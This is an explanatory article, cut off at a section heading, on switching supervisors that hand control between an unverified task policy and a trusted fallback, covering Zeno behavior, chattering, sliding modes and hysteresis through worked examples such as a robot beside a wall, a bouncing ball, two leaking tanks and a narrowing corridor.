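# Zeno Behavior, Chattering and Hysteresis When a Supervisor Switches Between Controllers

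## What is a switching supervisor?

A switching supervisor is the part of a control system that decides at each moment which of two controllers drives a machine. One controller does the machine's main job, such as steering a delivery robot along a pavement, and is often a neural network that nobody has proved safe. The other does much less, but engineers trust it to keep the machine out of danger or return it to safety. The supervisor passes control to the trusted controller when danger is close and passes it back when the danger is over.

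Some supervisors switch between controllers far too often. In a mathematical model, a supervisor can switch infinitely many times in a finite period, which control theorists call Zeno behavior, after Zeno of Elea's paradoxes of motion. A real machine cannot do that, but it can switch dozens of times a second, which engineers call chattering. A common countermeasure is hysteresis, in which the supervisor takes control at one threshold and returns it at another.

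### Two policies and a rule

A policy is a rule that turns the state of the machine into a command. The policy that pursues the goal is the task policy, and the trusted one is the fallback policy. Other names for the pair include primary and backup, advanced and baseline, and high-performance and high-assurance. Engineers call the whole arrangement a safety shield, a safety filter or runtime assurance, although "safety filter" also covers devices that slightly correct a command instead of replacing the policy behind it.

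The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller, a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a monitor that runs alongside them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not be equally capable. A fallback that can only stop a robot is enough wherever stopping is safe.

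The task policy can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no model of what the pilot was trying to do. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) says that a safety filter for a learned policy is likewise independent of the policy whose commands it checks.

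Such a check can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) added a Simplex supervisor to a policy trained by imitation to steer a wheeled robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. The supervisor's decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

The simplest switching rule compares a single number, the safety margin, with a threshold. The task policy acts while the margin is above the threshold, and the fallback acts otherwise. The margin can depend on the state alone, such as the distance to an obstacle, or also on the command that the task policy proposes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, find this all-or-nothing logic in most existing safety filters. They add that researchers have put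 much work into the fallback and the measure of safety, but rather little into the step that decides when and how the fallback acts.

The rule has no memory. It returns control the instant the margin rises above the threshold, whatever happened a moment before.

### What "safe" means

A set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. This depends on the controller as well as the system, so a set can be forward invariant under the fallback policy but not under the task policy.

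A safe set is a forward invariant set that contains no failures. It is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. They calculate that if a car can decelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared, it can stop within *x* metres only if its speed is no more than √(2*x*) metres per second. For a car one metre from the wall, that limit is about 1.4 metres per second.

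A barrier function *b* is a function of the state that is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. By Nagumo's theorem, under mild smoothness assumptions, if *b* does not decrease at any point of the boundary, the set is forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in it stay in it. An engineer can therefore verify that the state will remain in the set for all future time by checking only the velocities on the boundary.

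### A robot beside a wall

Most of the calculations can use one small example, in which a robot is *d* metres from a wall and *y* metres along it. The task policy gives *d*′ = −1 and *y*′ = 1, where the prime means the rate of change in metres per second, so the robot makes progress along the wall while drifting toward it. The fallback gives *d*′ = 2 and *y*′ = 0, which takes the robot directly away from the wall with no progress along it. The supervisor uses the task policy while *d* is above 1 and the fallback while *d* is 1 or less. The line *d* = 1 is the switching surface. The robot has no inertia, so its velocity changes the moment the policy does.

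With the barrier function *b* = *d* − 1, the fallback gives *b*′ = 2, so the region *d* ≥ 1 is forward invariant. The task policy gives *b*′ = −1, so the robot crosses the line.

The position changes smoothly and the choice of policy changes in jumps. A model with both kinds of change is a hybrid system, and it has four parts. For the robot they are:

- the flow set *C*, the states in which continuous motion can go on: the task policy in control with *d* ≥ 1, or the fallback in control with *d* ≤ 1;
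- the flow map *f*, the velocity in those states: (−1, 1) under the task policy and (2, 0) under the fallback;
- the jump set *D* (no relation to the distance *d*), the states in which an instantaneous change can happen: the task policy in control with *d* ≤ 1, or the fallback in control with *d* ≥ 1;
- the jump map *g*, the state just after the change: the other policy in control, with *d* and *y* as they were.

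An execution is one run of such a system, recorded as stretches of continuous motion separated by jumps. Several jumps can happen at the same instant, so time alone cannot order them. *Solution Concepts and Existence Results for Hybrid Systems with Continuous-time Inputs* (2026) therefore labels each state with both the time elapsed and the number of jumps so far. Suppose the robot starts 3 m from the wall with the task policy in control. The system flows for two seconds with the jump count at zero and reaches *d* = 1, *y* = 2. There it enters the jump set, and the fallback takes over at time 2, when the jump count becomes one.

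### Four ways the run can continue

The fallback now has control at exactly *d* = 1. That state is also in the jump set, so control returns to the task policy. Because *d* is still 1, control then switches back to the fallback. This cycle repeats, and the jump count grows without limit while the clock stays at two seconds.

This is the crudest form of Zeno behavior. In *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry define a Zeno execution as one with infinitely many jumps in a finite total duration, called the Zeno time. For the robot, the Zeno time is 2 seconds. In their examples, a bouncing ball and a pair of leaking water tanks, the gaps between jumps shrink toward zero, whereas the robot's gaps vanish at once. They remark that physical systems arguably never behave this way, and that the behavior arises because the model leaves something out. The robot's model leaves out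 the time a supervisor needs to read a sensor and act.

Suppose the supervisor reads the distance every 0.01 seconds and keeps its choice until the next reading. At a reading of 1.00 m it picks the fallback, which takes the robot to 1.02 m. The task policy then brings the robot back to 1.01 m and then to 1.00 m, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle lasts 0.03 seconds and contains two switches, so the supervisor switches about 67 times a second. This is called chattering. The number of switches in any period is finite, but the robot keeps moving rapidly back and forth across two centimetres.

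If the time between readings is *T*, the cycle lasts 3*T* and the distance swings by 2*T* metres. As *T* shrinks, so does the swing, and the robot's path approaches the straight line *d* = 1. Such motion along a switching surface is called a sliding mode. Both policies are needed to produce it, because the task policy pushes the robot toward the line from one side and the fallback pushes it back from the other. The robot's speed is an average of the speeds the two policies would give it. Often the same run can be described both as chattering, which refers to the control signal, and as sliding, which refers to the path.

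Now let *T* be a full second. The fallback carries the robot out to 3 m, and the task policy takes two seconds to bring it back to 1 m, so the supervisor switches twice every three seconds. This slow alternation isn't pathological, because each policy keeps control long enough to get something done. But with readings this far apart, a robot that reads 1.01 m keeps going for another second and ends up a centimetre from the wall.

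| Time between readings | Switches per second | Swing in distance | Average speed along the wall | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.67 | 2 m | 0.67 m/s | slow alternation |
| 0.01 s | 67 | 2 cm | 0.67 m/s | chattering |
| shrinking toward 0 | grows without limit | shrinks to 0 | 0.67 m/s | sliding mode, in the limit |
| exactly 0 | infinitely many at *t* = 2 s | none | undefined after *t* = 2 s | Zeno behavior |

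The boundary between slow alternation and chattering is not sharp and depends on how many switches the hardware and the task can tolerate. Average speed does not distinguish them. It is the same in the first two rows, because the robot covers 2*T* metres along the wall in every cycle of 3*T* seconds, whatever *T* is.

### Safe, and still switching too often

The robot that switches 67 times a second stays at least 0.99 m from the wall, so it is safe by any reasonable standard. Forward invariance means only that the state stays within a given set, however many switches that takes.

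Trouble at the boundary is not a rare accident. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the ideal filter as the least restrictive one, which overrides a command only if the command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. This aim is sensible because every needless intervention reduces performance, but it means that the filter does nothing until the system is at the boundary, and a task policy that gains from being near the boundary will keep returning to it. The robot beside the wall is an extreme example, because its task policy always heads for the line.

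Hobbs and colleagues say that abrupt switching wears actuators, interrupts on-board components and makes the ride unpleasant for passengers. They associate chatter mainly with supervisors that choose between two controllers, and say that filters which compute a small correction avoid it. Jäger and colleagues attribute chatter to those same filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the safety constraint on and off repeatedly. The two groups disagree partly because they use the word differently. Hobbs and colleagues mean a command that changes abruptly with the state, while Jäger and colleagues mean a constraint that switches on and off over time. A smooth formula rules out the first kind of chatter in theory, but a noisy machine may still chatter.

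Frequent switching can also keep the robot from completing its task. If the fallback backs up along the wall as well, with *y*′ = −2, the task policy gains 2*T* metres in each cycle and the fallback loses 2*T*. The robot stays safe but never makes net progress. Filters that correct commands without switching can get stuck too. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the filtered system had two unwanted resting points on the edge of a disk-shaped safe set. From a whole region of starting states, the system was drawn to one of these points and never reached the goal.

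If a policy is still learning, a supervisor that intervenes constantly can also prolong the behavior that triggers the interventions. Cao and colleagues point out that whenever the fallback replaces the learner's action, the machine's behavior no longer depends on the learner, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. They also argue that abrupt changes near the boundary make the learner's estimates noisier.

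A safety guarantee may fail when its proof assumes something that rapid switching breaks. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that guarantees proved in continuous time do not automatically extend to controllers that act on samples or with a delay. The earlier robot example is a mild case, since with readings every 0.01 seconds the robot can dip a centimetre below the line it was never supposed to cross.

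The result is worse if the motors are slow and the sensor is poor. Suppose the wheels take 0.05 seconds to respond after each handover, during which the robot keeps its old velocity, and the distance readings have errors uniformly distributed up to 30 cm either way. At a true distance of 0.9 m, a third of the readings come out above 1 m, and each of those returns control to the task policy. The chance that five readings in a row leave the fallback in charge is about one in eight. Most of the time, then, the supervisor switches to the fallback and back again before the wheels have responded, and the robot keeps moving toward the wall at 1 metre per second. Even a correct proof that the fallback is safe does not rule this out, because it assumes the fallback stays in control long enough to act.

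In the idealized model, where the supervisor reacts instantly, the distance never drops below 1 m during the execution, but the execution covers only the first two seconds.

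## When do infinitely many switches occur in finite time?

For the robot at the wall, every switch after the first two seconds happens at the same instant, because the supervisor uses the same line to switch to the fallback and to switch back. Infinitely many switches can also occur in finite time when each controller runs for a nonzero time before the next switch, provided these times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

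### A bouncing ball

The standard example has no supervisor in it. Johansson, in *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, a set of lecture notes, follows a ball that leaves the ground at 10 metres per second, with gravity *g* rounded to 10. Each bounce reverses the ball's velocity and halves its speed, so the coefficient of restitution *c* is 1/2. A ball that leaves the ground at speed *v* lands again after 2*v*/*g* seconds. The first flight therefore lasts 2 seconds, the next one 1 second, the next half a second, and the total is

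2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 seconds.

The tenth bounce occurs at about 3.996 seconds, with infinitely many still to come. For other values the sum is 2*v*/(*g*(1 − *c*)), so raising *c* to 0.9 extends the total time to 20 seconds, which is still finite.

Infinitely many switches occur in finite time when the gaps between them have a finite sum. Gaps can shrink toward zero and still have an infinite sum, as gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 seconds and so on do. The gaps between the ball's bounces have a finite sum because each is a fixed fraction of the one before.

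That fraction comes from a symmetry. A ball launched at half the speed traces the same arc at a quarter of the height in half the time. Goebel and Teel, in *Zeno behavior in homogeneous hybrid systems*, generalize this to any system whose small motions are scaled copies of its large ones. Such a system can be Zeno if the smaller copies take less time. When they take just as long, like the small swings of a pendulum, the system needs infinitely many periods of equal length to settle, so Zeno behavior is typically impossible. The exceptions involve runs made up only of jumps.

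### Two tanks and one hose

In Johansson's water-tank example, a controller switches one hose between two leaking tanks. Tank 1 loses 2 litres a second, tank 2 loses 3, and the hose supplies 4 to whichever tank it is filling. Both tanks start with 2 litres, and the controller has to keep at least 1 litre in each. Whenever the tank without the hose falls to 1 litre, the controller moves the hose to it.

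While the hose fills tank 1, that tank gains 2 litres a second (4 in, 2 out) and tank 2 loses 3. While it fills tank 2, that tank gains 1 litre a second (4 in, 3 out) and tank 1 loses 2.

Suppose the hose starts in tank 1. Tank 2 has 1 litre to spare and loses 3 a second, so the hose moves after 1/3 of a second, when tank 1 holds 2⅔ litres. Tank 1 now has 5/3 litres to spare and loses 2 a second, so the hose stays in tank 2 for 5/6 of a second. Tank 2 gains 5/6 of a litre in that time, which it loses in 5/18 of a second after the hose moves back, and so on.

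| Leg | Hose fills | Duration (s) | Clock at end (s) | Tank 1 at end (litres) | Tank 2 at end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tank 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.667 | 1 |
| 2 | tank 2 | 0.833 | 1.167 | 1 | 1.833 |
| 3 | tank 1 | 0.278 | 1.444 | 1.556 | 1 |
| 4 | tank 2 | 0.278 | 1.722 | 1 | 1.278 |
| 5 | tank 1 | 0.093 | 1.815 | 1.185 | 1 |
| 6 | tank 2 | 0.093 | 1.907 | 1 | 1.093 |

From the third leg on, each pair of legs takes a third as long as the pair before. Legs 3 and 4 together last 5/9 of a second, and legs 5 and 6 last 5/27. The first two legs took 7/6 of a second, so the total is

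7/6 + (5/9)(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 7/6 + 5/6 = 2 seconds.

The factor of three comes from the flow rates. While tank 2 drains, tank 1 gains 2 litres for every 3 that tank 2 loses. While tank 1 drains, tank 2 gains 1 litre for every 2 that tank 1 loses, so over a full cycle the spare water shrinks to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of what it was. *Sufficient Conditions for the Existence of Zeno Behavior* (Ames, Abate and Sastry) proves that a product below 1 is enough for Zeno behavior in a class of systems that includes the tanks. If the inflow *w* exceeds each of the outflows *v*₁ and *v*₂, the product is (*w* − *v*₁)(*w* − *v*₂)/(*v*₁*v*₂), which is below 1 exactly when *w* is less than *v*₁ + *v*₂.

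We can also get the 2 seconds more quickly from the total volume. The two tanks together lose 5 − 4 = 1 litre a second wherever the hose points. They start with 2 litres more than the controller has to preserve, so this surplus is gone after 2 seconds.

### The same numbers in a corridor

The same arithmetic can apply to a safety shield that guards two constraints. Suppose a robot drives forward at 1 metre per second down a corridor whose walls each angle inward by half a metre for every metre of length. The shield has to keep 1 metre clear on both sides. As fallback moves, it steers the robot right at 2.5 metres per second when the left clearance falls to 1 metre, and left at 1.5 metres per second when the right clearance falls to 1 metre.

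When the robot steers right, its clearance grows by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 metres per second on the left and shrinks by 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 on the right. When it steers left, its clearance shrinks by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on the left and grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the right. These are the same rates as for the two tanks, so if the robot starts in the middle of the corridor, where the corridor is 4 metres wide, and steers right first, its clearances follow the table above line by line, with metres in place of litres. After 2 seconds, the corridor is 2 metres wide, the robot has 1 metre on each side, and the model has switched infinitely many times.

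Each move restores the clearance it is meant to restore, as when steering right increases the clearance on the left. But each correction takes away more clearance on the other side than it adds on its own. If the robot stops driving forward, the walls stop closing in. Every metre gained on one side is then exactly one metre lost on the other, so the product of the ratios is 1 and the legs no longer shrink. The robot still swings from side to side, but only a finite number of times in any finite period.

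### Shrinking gaps and zero gaps

Ames and colleagues call an execution *genuinely Zeno* if every gap between switches is longer than zero, as with the ball, the tanks and the corridor. They call it *chattering Zeno* if every gap from some switch onward is exactly zero, as with the robot at the wall. Johansson gives a simpler example of chattering Zeno, in which a point moves toward zero at speed 1 from either side and all the switches happen the moment it arrives.

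A chattering Zeno execution has infinitely many switches at a single time, unlike chattering in a real machine, where many switches occur at different times. Both happen when two policies push the state toward a switching surface from opposite sides. For this case, Ames and colleagues point to Filippov solutions, which replace the endless switching with motion along the surface.

The two definitions do not cover every Zeno execution. If the tank controller always passes through a "valve closed" mode of zero duration before it moves the hose, the gaps between its switches alternate between zero and positive. The execution is then Zeno but fits neither definition.

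Other authors define Zeno behavior differently. Johansson's definition covers both patterns and the mixed case. Goebel and Teel exclude executions that end in an endless string of instantaneous jumps, so by their definition the robot at the wall is not Zeno. Under this narrower definition, a proof that a supervisor "has no Zeno solutions" would not rule out the endless jumps at the wall.

Chattering Zeno behavior is also easier to detect than genuine Zeno behavior. An engineer can detect it by checking only the velocities on the two sides of a switching surface. Genuine Zeno behavior depends on a whole cycle of modes, and in 2005 Ames and colleagues wrote that nobody had a general way to detect it.

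Zeno behavior is not always a design fault. Johansson and colleagues mention Fuller's phenomenon, which arises when a cart with limited thrust has to return to a mark while minimizing the integral over time of its distance from the mark raised to a power above 1. The optimal controller switches between full thrust in one direction and full thrust in the other infinitely often in a finite time.

### What a Zeno execution needs

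Some conditions for Zeno behavior depend only on the modes and their boundaries, so checking them does not require solving for the motion. A mode here means a choice of controller, such as "task policy in control" or "hose in tank 1".

The simplest condition in Johansson's notes is that a Zeno execution needs a cycle of modes. With finitely many modes, a system that can never return to a mode it has left can switch only finitely often. A supervisor that latches, keeping the fallback in control after its first activation, therefore cannot be Zeno. The cycle can be as short as one mode that leads back to itself, as with the ball. But a cycle does not guarantee Zeno behavior, since tanks with an inflow of 6 litres a second have the same two modes and never run short of water.

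A Zeno execution exists if the system can reach a state from which a series of jumps leads back to exactly the same state, because the system can then go round this loop forever without any time passing. The robot at the wall is caught in such a loop at *d* = 1.

If switches change the mode but not the physical state, each Zeno execution converges to a single physical state. This is because, under Johansson's assumptions, the system's speed stays below some number *K*, so with *s* seconds left before the Zeno time it can travel at most *Ks* farther. That distance goes to zero as *s* does.

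Most supervisors meet the condition, since handing over from one policy to another does not move the robot. The result can fail when a switch does move the system. Johansson describes a ball bouncing on two floors, one 5 metres above the other, where a bounce can move the ball from one floor to the other. The bounces shrink to nothing in a finite time, but the ball keeps jumping between the two heights in no regular order, so it never settles on one position. The result also does not cover a supervisor that resets a timer or an integrator at each switch, if the timer or integrator counts as part of the state.

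Under two further conditions, the limit point lies on the edge of the region where a mode can operate, for every mode that keeps recurring. First, no switch may take the state farther from the origin, which is always true when switches leave the physical state unchanged. Second, the system may switch only at the edge of the current mode's region. In the tank example, one mode has its edge at 1 litre in tank 2 and the other at 1 litre in tank 1, so the limit is the point where both tanks hold 1 litre.

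A system with several recurring modes cannot be Zeno if its edges never meet and its motion stays bounded. At the wall, both policies have their edge at *d* = 1. If the supervisor keeps the fallback in control until *d* = 1.2, the edges become two parallel lines and the Zeno execution disappears. This is the basic argument for a hysteresis band. In the corridor, a hysteresis band alone does not work, because one edge depends on the left clearance and the other on the right. Raising either threshold only moves the point where the edges cross.

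A theorem by Sussmann, which Shen states in *Robust Non-Zenoness of Piecewise Analytic Systems with Applications to Complementarity Systems* (2010), also rules out Zeno behavior in some systems. The velocity must not jump at the boundary between modes, and the velocities and boundaries must be analytic, which roughly means that power series describe them. The number of switches in any finite period then has an upper limit, as long as the state stays in a bounded region. Shen proves that one such limit can hold across a range of starting states and parameter values. For a shield, the theorem applies if the task policy and the fallback give the robot the same velocity on the switching surface, but at the wall their velocities differ.

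The condition on the boundaries matters because an irregular boundary can cause Zeno behavior on its own. In another of Johansson's examples, a point moves from −1 toward 0 at speed 1 in both modes and changes mode whenever *x* sin(1/*x*) changes sign. The sign changes infinitely often before the point reaches 0, so infinitely many switches occur within 1 second.

### Tests that do not need a solution

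Few robots are simple enough to add up the times between switches by hand. An alternative is to treat the velocities as constant near a suspected limit point. Ames, Abate and Sastry prove in *Sufficient Conditions for the Existence of Zeno Behavior in a Class of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* that this works for a class of two-dimensional systems, using only the velocity of each mode at that point. They require every gain-to-loss ratio to be below 1, not just the product of the ratios. The tanks meet this condition, with ratios of 2/3 and 1/2.

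A more general test uses Lyapunov functions. In ordinary stability theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere and never rises, so the system cannot drift away. In a Zeno system, a *Zeno equilibrium* takes the place of the resting point. It is a set of points, one for each mode, where every switch leads from one point in the set to the next and the velocity at each point is nonzero. For the tanks, it is 1 litre in each tank, in both modes. The equilibrium is *Zeno stable* if every execution that starts close enough to it is Zeno and converges to it.

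Lamperski and Ames found conditions for this. As Murti and Peet (2014) state them in *Using SOS for Analysis of Zeno Stability in Hybrid systems*, they apply to a system that runs through its modes in a fixed cycle and has an isolated Zeno equilibrium, with no others nearby. Each mode *q* needs two smooth functions of the state, *V*<sub>q</sub> and *B*<sub>q</sub>, which near the equilibrium satisfy the following:

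- *V*<sub>q</sub> is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it does not rise during continuous motion.
- At a switch from mode *q* to mode *q*′, the new value *V*<sub>q′</sub> is at most *r*<sub>q</sub> times the old value *V*<sub>q</sub>. No *r*<sub>q</sub> exceeds 1, and at least one is below 1.
- *B*<sub>q</sub> is never negative, and it falls strictly during continuous motion.
- Just after a switch, *B*<sub>q</sub> is at most a constant times a power of *V*<sub>q</sub>.

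*V* measures how much motion is left, and it shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every cycle. *B* is a countdown, and each leg has to end before it reaches zero. By the last condition, the countdown starts from a lower and lower value as *V* shrinks. The legs therefore shorten at least as fast as the terms of a geometric series, so their total duration is finite.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *A Sum-of-Squares Approach to the Analysis of Zeno Stability* (Murti and Peet, 2013), uses a simpler version with one function per mode. *V* must fall at some fixed rate *γ* or faster during continuous motion, and the same rule as before applies at switches. If *V* starts at *V*₀, the whole execution can last at most *V*₀/*γ* seconds.

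The tanks pass this test too. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the spare litres in the two tanks. Let *V* = 1.2*m*₁ + *m*₂ while the hose fills tank 1, and *V* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ while it fills tank 2. *V* changes at a rate of 1.2 × 2 − 3 = −0.6 in the first mode and −2 + 1 = −1 in the second. When the hose leaves tank 1, *m*₂ is zero, so *V* drops from 1.2*m*₁ to *m*₁. When it leaves tank 2, *m*₁ is zero and *V* stays the same. With *V*₀ = 2.2 and *γ* = 0.6, the execution must end within 3.7 seconds. It actually ends after 2 seconds, so the bound is loose, but it can be calculated without tracing each switch.

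For harder systems, a computer can search for *V*. Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It is easier to check whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For example, *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*² equals (*x* − *y*)² + *y*². A polynomial *p* is a sum of squares exactly when it has the form *Z*ᵀ*QZ*, where *Z* is a list of products of the variables and *Q* is a positive semidefinite matrix. A convex optimization program can search for such a *Q* in polynomial time.

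The conditions on *V* only have to hold in part of the state space, such as where some polynomial *g* is at least zero. To show that *p* is nonnegative there, it is enough to find a sum of squares *s* for which *p* − *sg* is also a sum of squares. Murti and Peet rewrite every condition of the test in this form and use the program to search for all the unknown polynomials at once. They also let parameters of the system vary within a known range.

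The program's output needs checking by hand. In Murti and Peet's three-mode example, it reportedly found suitable polynomials of degree 8, but for the system as printed, they cannot satisfy the conditions exactly. The velocity in two of the three modes shrinks to zero at the origin, the supposed limit point, and no polynomial *V* can fall at a fixed rate near a point where the velocity goes to zero. The cause may be a misprint or the solver's numerical tolerance.

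The requirement that the equilibrium be isolated also restricts the result for robots, because at the wall every point of the line *d* = 1 is a Zeno equilibrium. Lamperski and Ames, in *On the Existence of Zeno Behavior in Hybrid Systems* (2008), handle such cases by mapping the system near the equilibrium to a pair of numbers, one that runs down to zero in each mode and one that builds up meanwhile. If the ratios of build-up to run-down multiply to less than 1 around the cycle, and some conditions on the switches hold, every execution that starts near the equilibrium is Zeno. This is the tank calculation with bounds in place of exact rates. They apply the test to a ball on a wavy surface and to a pendulum that knocks against its cart. For mechanical systems like these, the test reduces to checking that each impact removes some but not all of the speed and that the forces press the parts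 back together.

### A single theorem for several kinds of stability

*Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (Moeller and Ames, 2026) derives tests of this kind from one general theorem. A coalgebra is a collection of states with a map that assigns to each state what can happen next. For a hybrid system, the map gives each state a velocity and a set of possible jumps. A Lyapunov function is then a map from a complicated system to a simple one whose behavior is known, and different simple systems yield different kinds of stability.

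The simple system used for Zeno stability has two variables. The first, *r*, is a countdown for the current leg and falls at a constant rate *c*. The second, *a*, is the starting value of *r* for the next leg. When *r* reaches zero, it resets to *a*, and *a* shrinks to *λa*, where *λ* is below 1, so the durations of the legs form a geometric series.

To compare a real system with it, an engineer needs a function *V*<sub>c</sub> that plays the part of *r* and a function *V*<sub>d</sub> that plays the part of *a*. *V*<sub>c</sub> must fall at rate *c* or faster and equal zero at every switch. Just after the switch it may be no larger than *V*<sub>d</sub> was just before. *V*<sub>d</sub> must not rise during continuous motion and must shrink by the factor *λ* or more at every switch. The total duration is then at most

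*V*<sub>c</sub>/*c* + *V*<sub>d</sub>/(*c*(1 − *λ*)),

with both functions evaluated at the start.

Moeller and Ames apply the bound to the bouncing ball. With the functions they choose, a ball launched at 10 metres per second with restitution 1/2 must stop bouncing within 2 + 4 = 6 seconds, though it actually stops after 4. The bound is too large because their *V*<sub>d</sub> is based on the speed before the next impact. Multiplying *V*<sub>d</sub> by the restitution makes it match the length of the next flight, and the bound becomes exactly 2 + 2 = 4 seconds.

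The practical advantage of this test is its explicit time bound, but it requires *V*<sub>d</sub> to shrink at every switch, while the older test requires shrinkage at only one switch per cycle. In the tank table, legs 3 and 4 are equally long, so the length of the next leg cannot serve as *V*<sub>d</sub> unless the engineer weights it differently in the two modes. Moeller and Ames also show how to transfer a stability proof from one system to another, for example from the bouncing ball to more complicated mechanical systems with impacts.

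### When no switching rule can succeed

The corridor robot fails for a different reason from the robot at the wall. Its two moves, in any order, cannot keep both clearances at 1 metre for longer than 2 seconds. The shield tries to maintain those clearances by switching faster and faster, and fails. Heymann, Lin and colleagues (2005) observe in *Analysis of Zeno behaviors in a class of hybrid systems* that Zeno behavior can occur when a controller tries to keep a system within its limits in this way.

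The method turns this into a test for systems in which every quantity changes at a constant rate in each mode. The matrix *K* holds these rates, with a row for each quantity and a column for each mode. The state lists each quantity measured from its limit, so every entry must stay at or above zero. The vector *α* lists the time shares, the fractions of the elapsed time that the system has spent in each mode. After *t* seconds the state is *x*₀ + *tKα*, where *x*₀ is the starting state, so for given time shares the order of the switches doesn't affect the state.

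A system is *strongly Zeno* if all its runs are Zeno. *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems*, a longer manuscript by the same group (Heymann, Lin and colleagues), proves that this happens exactly when no time shares satisfy *Kα* ≥ 0, meaning no mixture of the modes keeps every quantity from falling on average. Without such a mixture, some quantity must run out in finite time, however the controller switches. If a mixture does exist, the controller can alternate between the modes in those proportions, switching often enough to stay close to a straight path that never leaves the allowed region. The theorem assumes, among other things, that every mode makes at least one quantity fall and that the system starts strictly inside its limits.

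In the corridor, let *p* be the share of time spent steering right. The left clearance does not shrink if 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, so *p* must be at least 1/2. The right clearance does not shrink if −3*p* + (1 − *p*) ≥ 0, so *p* can be at most 1/4. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so the system is strongly Zeno.

The theorem does not apply at the wall, because the fallback does not make any quantity fall, but the same arithmetic on time shares gives a different answer there. The distance to the wall holds steady or grows as long as the task policy has control for at most two-thirds of the time. The 1-metre limit is therefore achievable, and the Zeno execution comes from the supervisor's rule.

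This distinction matters for Heymann and colleagues' claim in the manuscript that forcing a delay between switches will not be a fruitful way to deal with Zeno systems. They are right about the corridor, because it is still too narrow after 2 seconds even though a delay makes the number of switches finite. The claim is too sweeping for the robot at the wall, since a delay of 0.01 seconds between readings let the execution continue, with a loss of one centimetre.

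Other systems fall between these cases, with some runs that are Zeno and others that are not. Heymann and colleagues found an exact condition for Zeno runs to exist when there are as many quantities as modes and the rate matrix has full rank, but they left the general case open. They also extended their results to systems whose rates are known only within bounds. Such conditions are useful because Zeno behavior quickly becomes hard to judge by intuition as modes are added. In their simulation of three tanks, the order of the switches was highly irregular and the water levels showed no obvious pattern, yet the switches still accumulated in a finite time.

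The corridor robot becomes a mixed case if it can also reverse. Backing up at 1 metre per second adds half a metre of clearance per second on each side. A run is still Zeno if the robot only swerves from side to side, but not if it reverses soon enough.

Heymann and colleagues show that a Zeno system can have safety controllers, such as shields, without having one that intervenes least, which disproved an earlier conjecture. The corridor example suggests why. If the task policy chooses the swerves and the shield forces the robot to reverse after the tenth switch, the robot stays safe because both clearances are still at least 1 metre. Waiting until the eleventh switch is also safe and interferes less, and waiting until the twelfth is safe and interferes even less. The shield can always safely wait for one more switch, so no such shield intervenes least. A shield that waits for the last switch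 before the Zeno time never acts, because there is no last switch.

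## What can a Zeno model say about safety?

In the two-tank model, both tanks stay at or above their 1-litre limit throughout every execution. A verification tool that listed all the states the model can reach would find no violation and report the controller as safe. But an execution that starts with 2 litres in each tank covers only 2 seconds. The model defines no water levels after that, while real tanks would go on losing a combined 1 litre a second. As Johansson notes, the Zeno time is roughly when the total volume in a real installation would drop below the sum of the two limits. The safety result therefore applies only until about the time when at least one real tank would fall below its limit.

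The proof is valid for every state in the execution, but the execution contains no states after the Zeno time, so the proof guarantees nothing from then on. The corridor robot from the previous section has the same problem with worse consequences. Its clearances never fall below 1 metre in the model, but the model stops after 2 seconds and the walls meet after 4. A program that searches for safe switching rules could return the corridor rule as a valid answer, because a rule that keeps the model's time from passing 2 seconds meets the specification.

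### A complete solution can still end

Proofs with barrier functions can also show only that a solution stays in the safe set for as long as the solution lasts. The main theorem of *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) establishes this property, called forward pre-invariance. Full forward invariance also requires every maximal solution (one that cannot be extended) to be complete.

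A solution can be "complete" without lasting forever. Dashkovskiy and Feketa (2017), in *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems*, give the usual definition: a solution is complete if either the elapsed time or the number of jumps grows without limit. A Zeno execution has infinitely many jumps, so it is complete. The set of states with at least 1 litre in each tank is then forward invariant in the full technical sense, although the executions end after 2 seconds.

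One Zeno component can also limit how far in time a model's claims about its other components extend. Dashkovskiy and Feketa model two bouncing balls that never touch each other as one hybrid system, with starting heights of 3 and 1. Suppose these heights are in metres, both balls start at rest, and *g* is 10 and the restitution 1/2, as before. The lower ball reaches its Zeno time after 1.34 seconds. Time in the model stops there for both balls, with the other ball 59 centimetres above the floor, so the model never reaches the moment when that ball comes to rest. In a joint model of two robots, a Zeno supervisor on one would likewise end the safety claim for both.

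### Regularization

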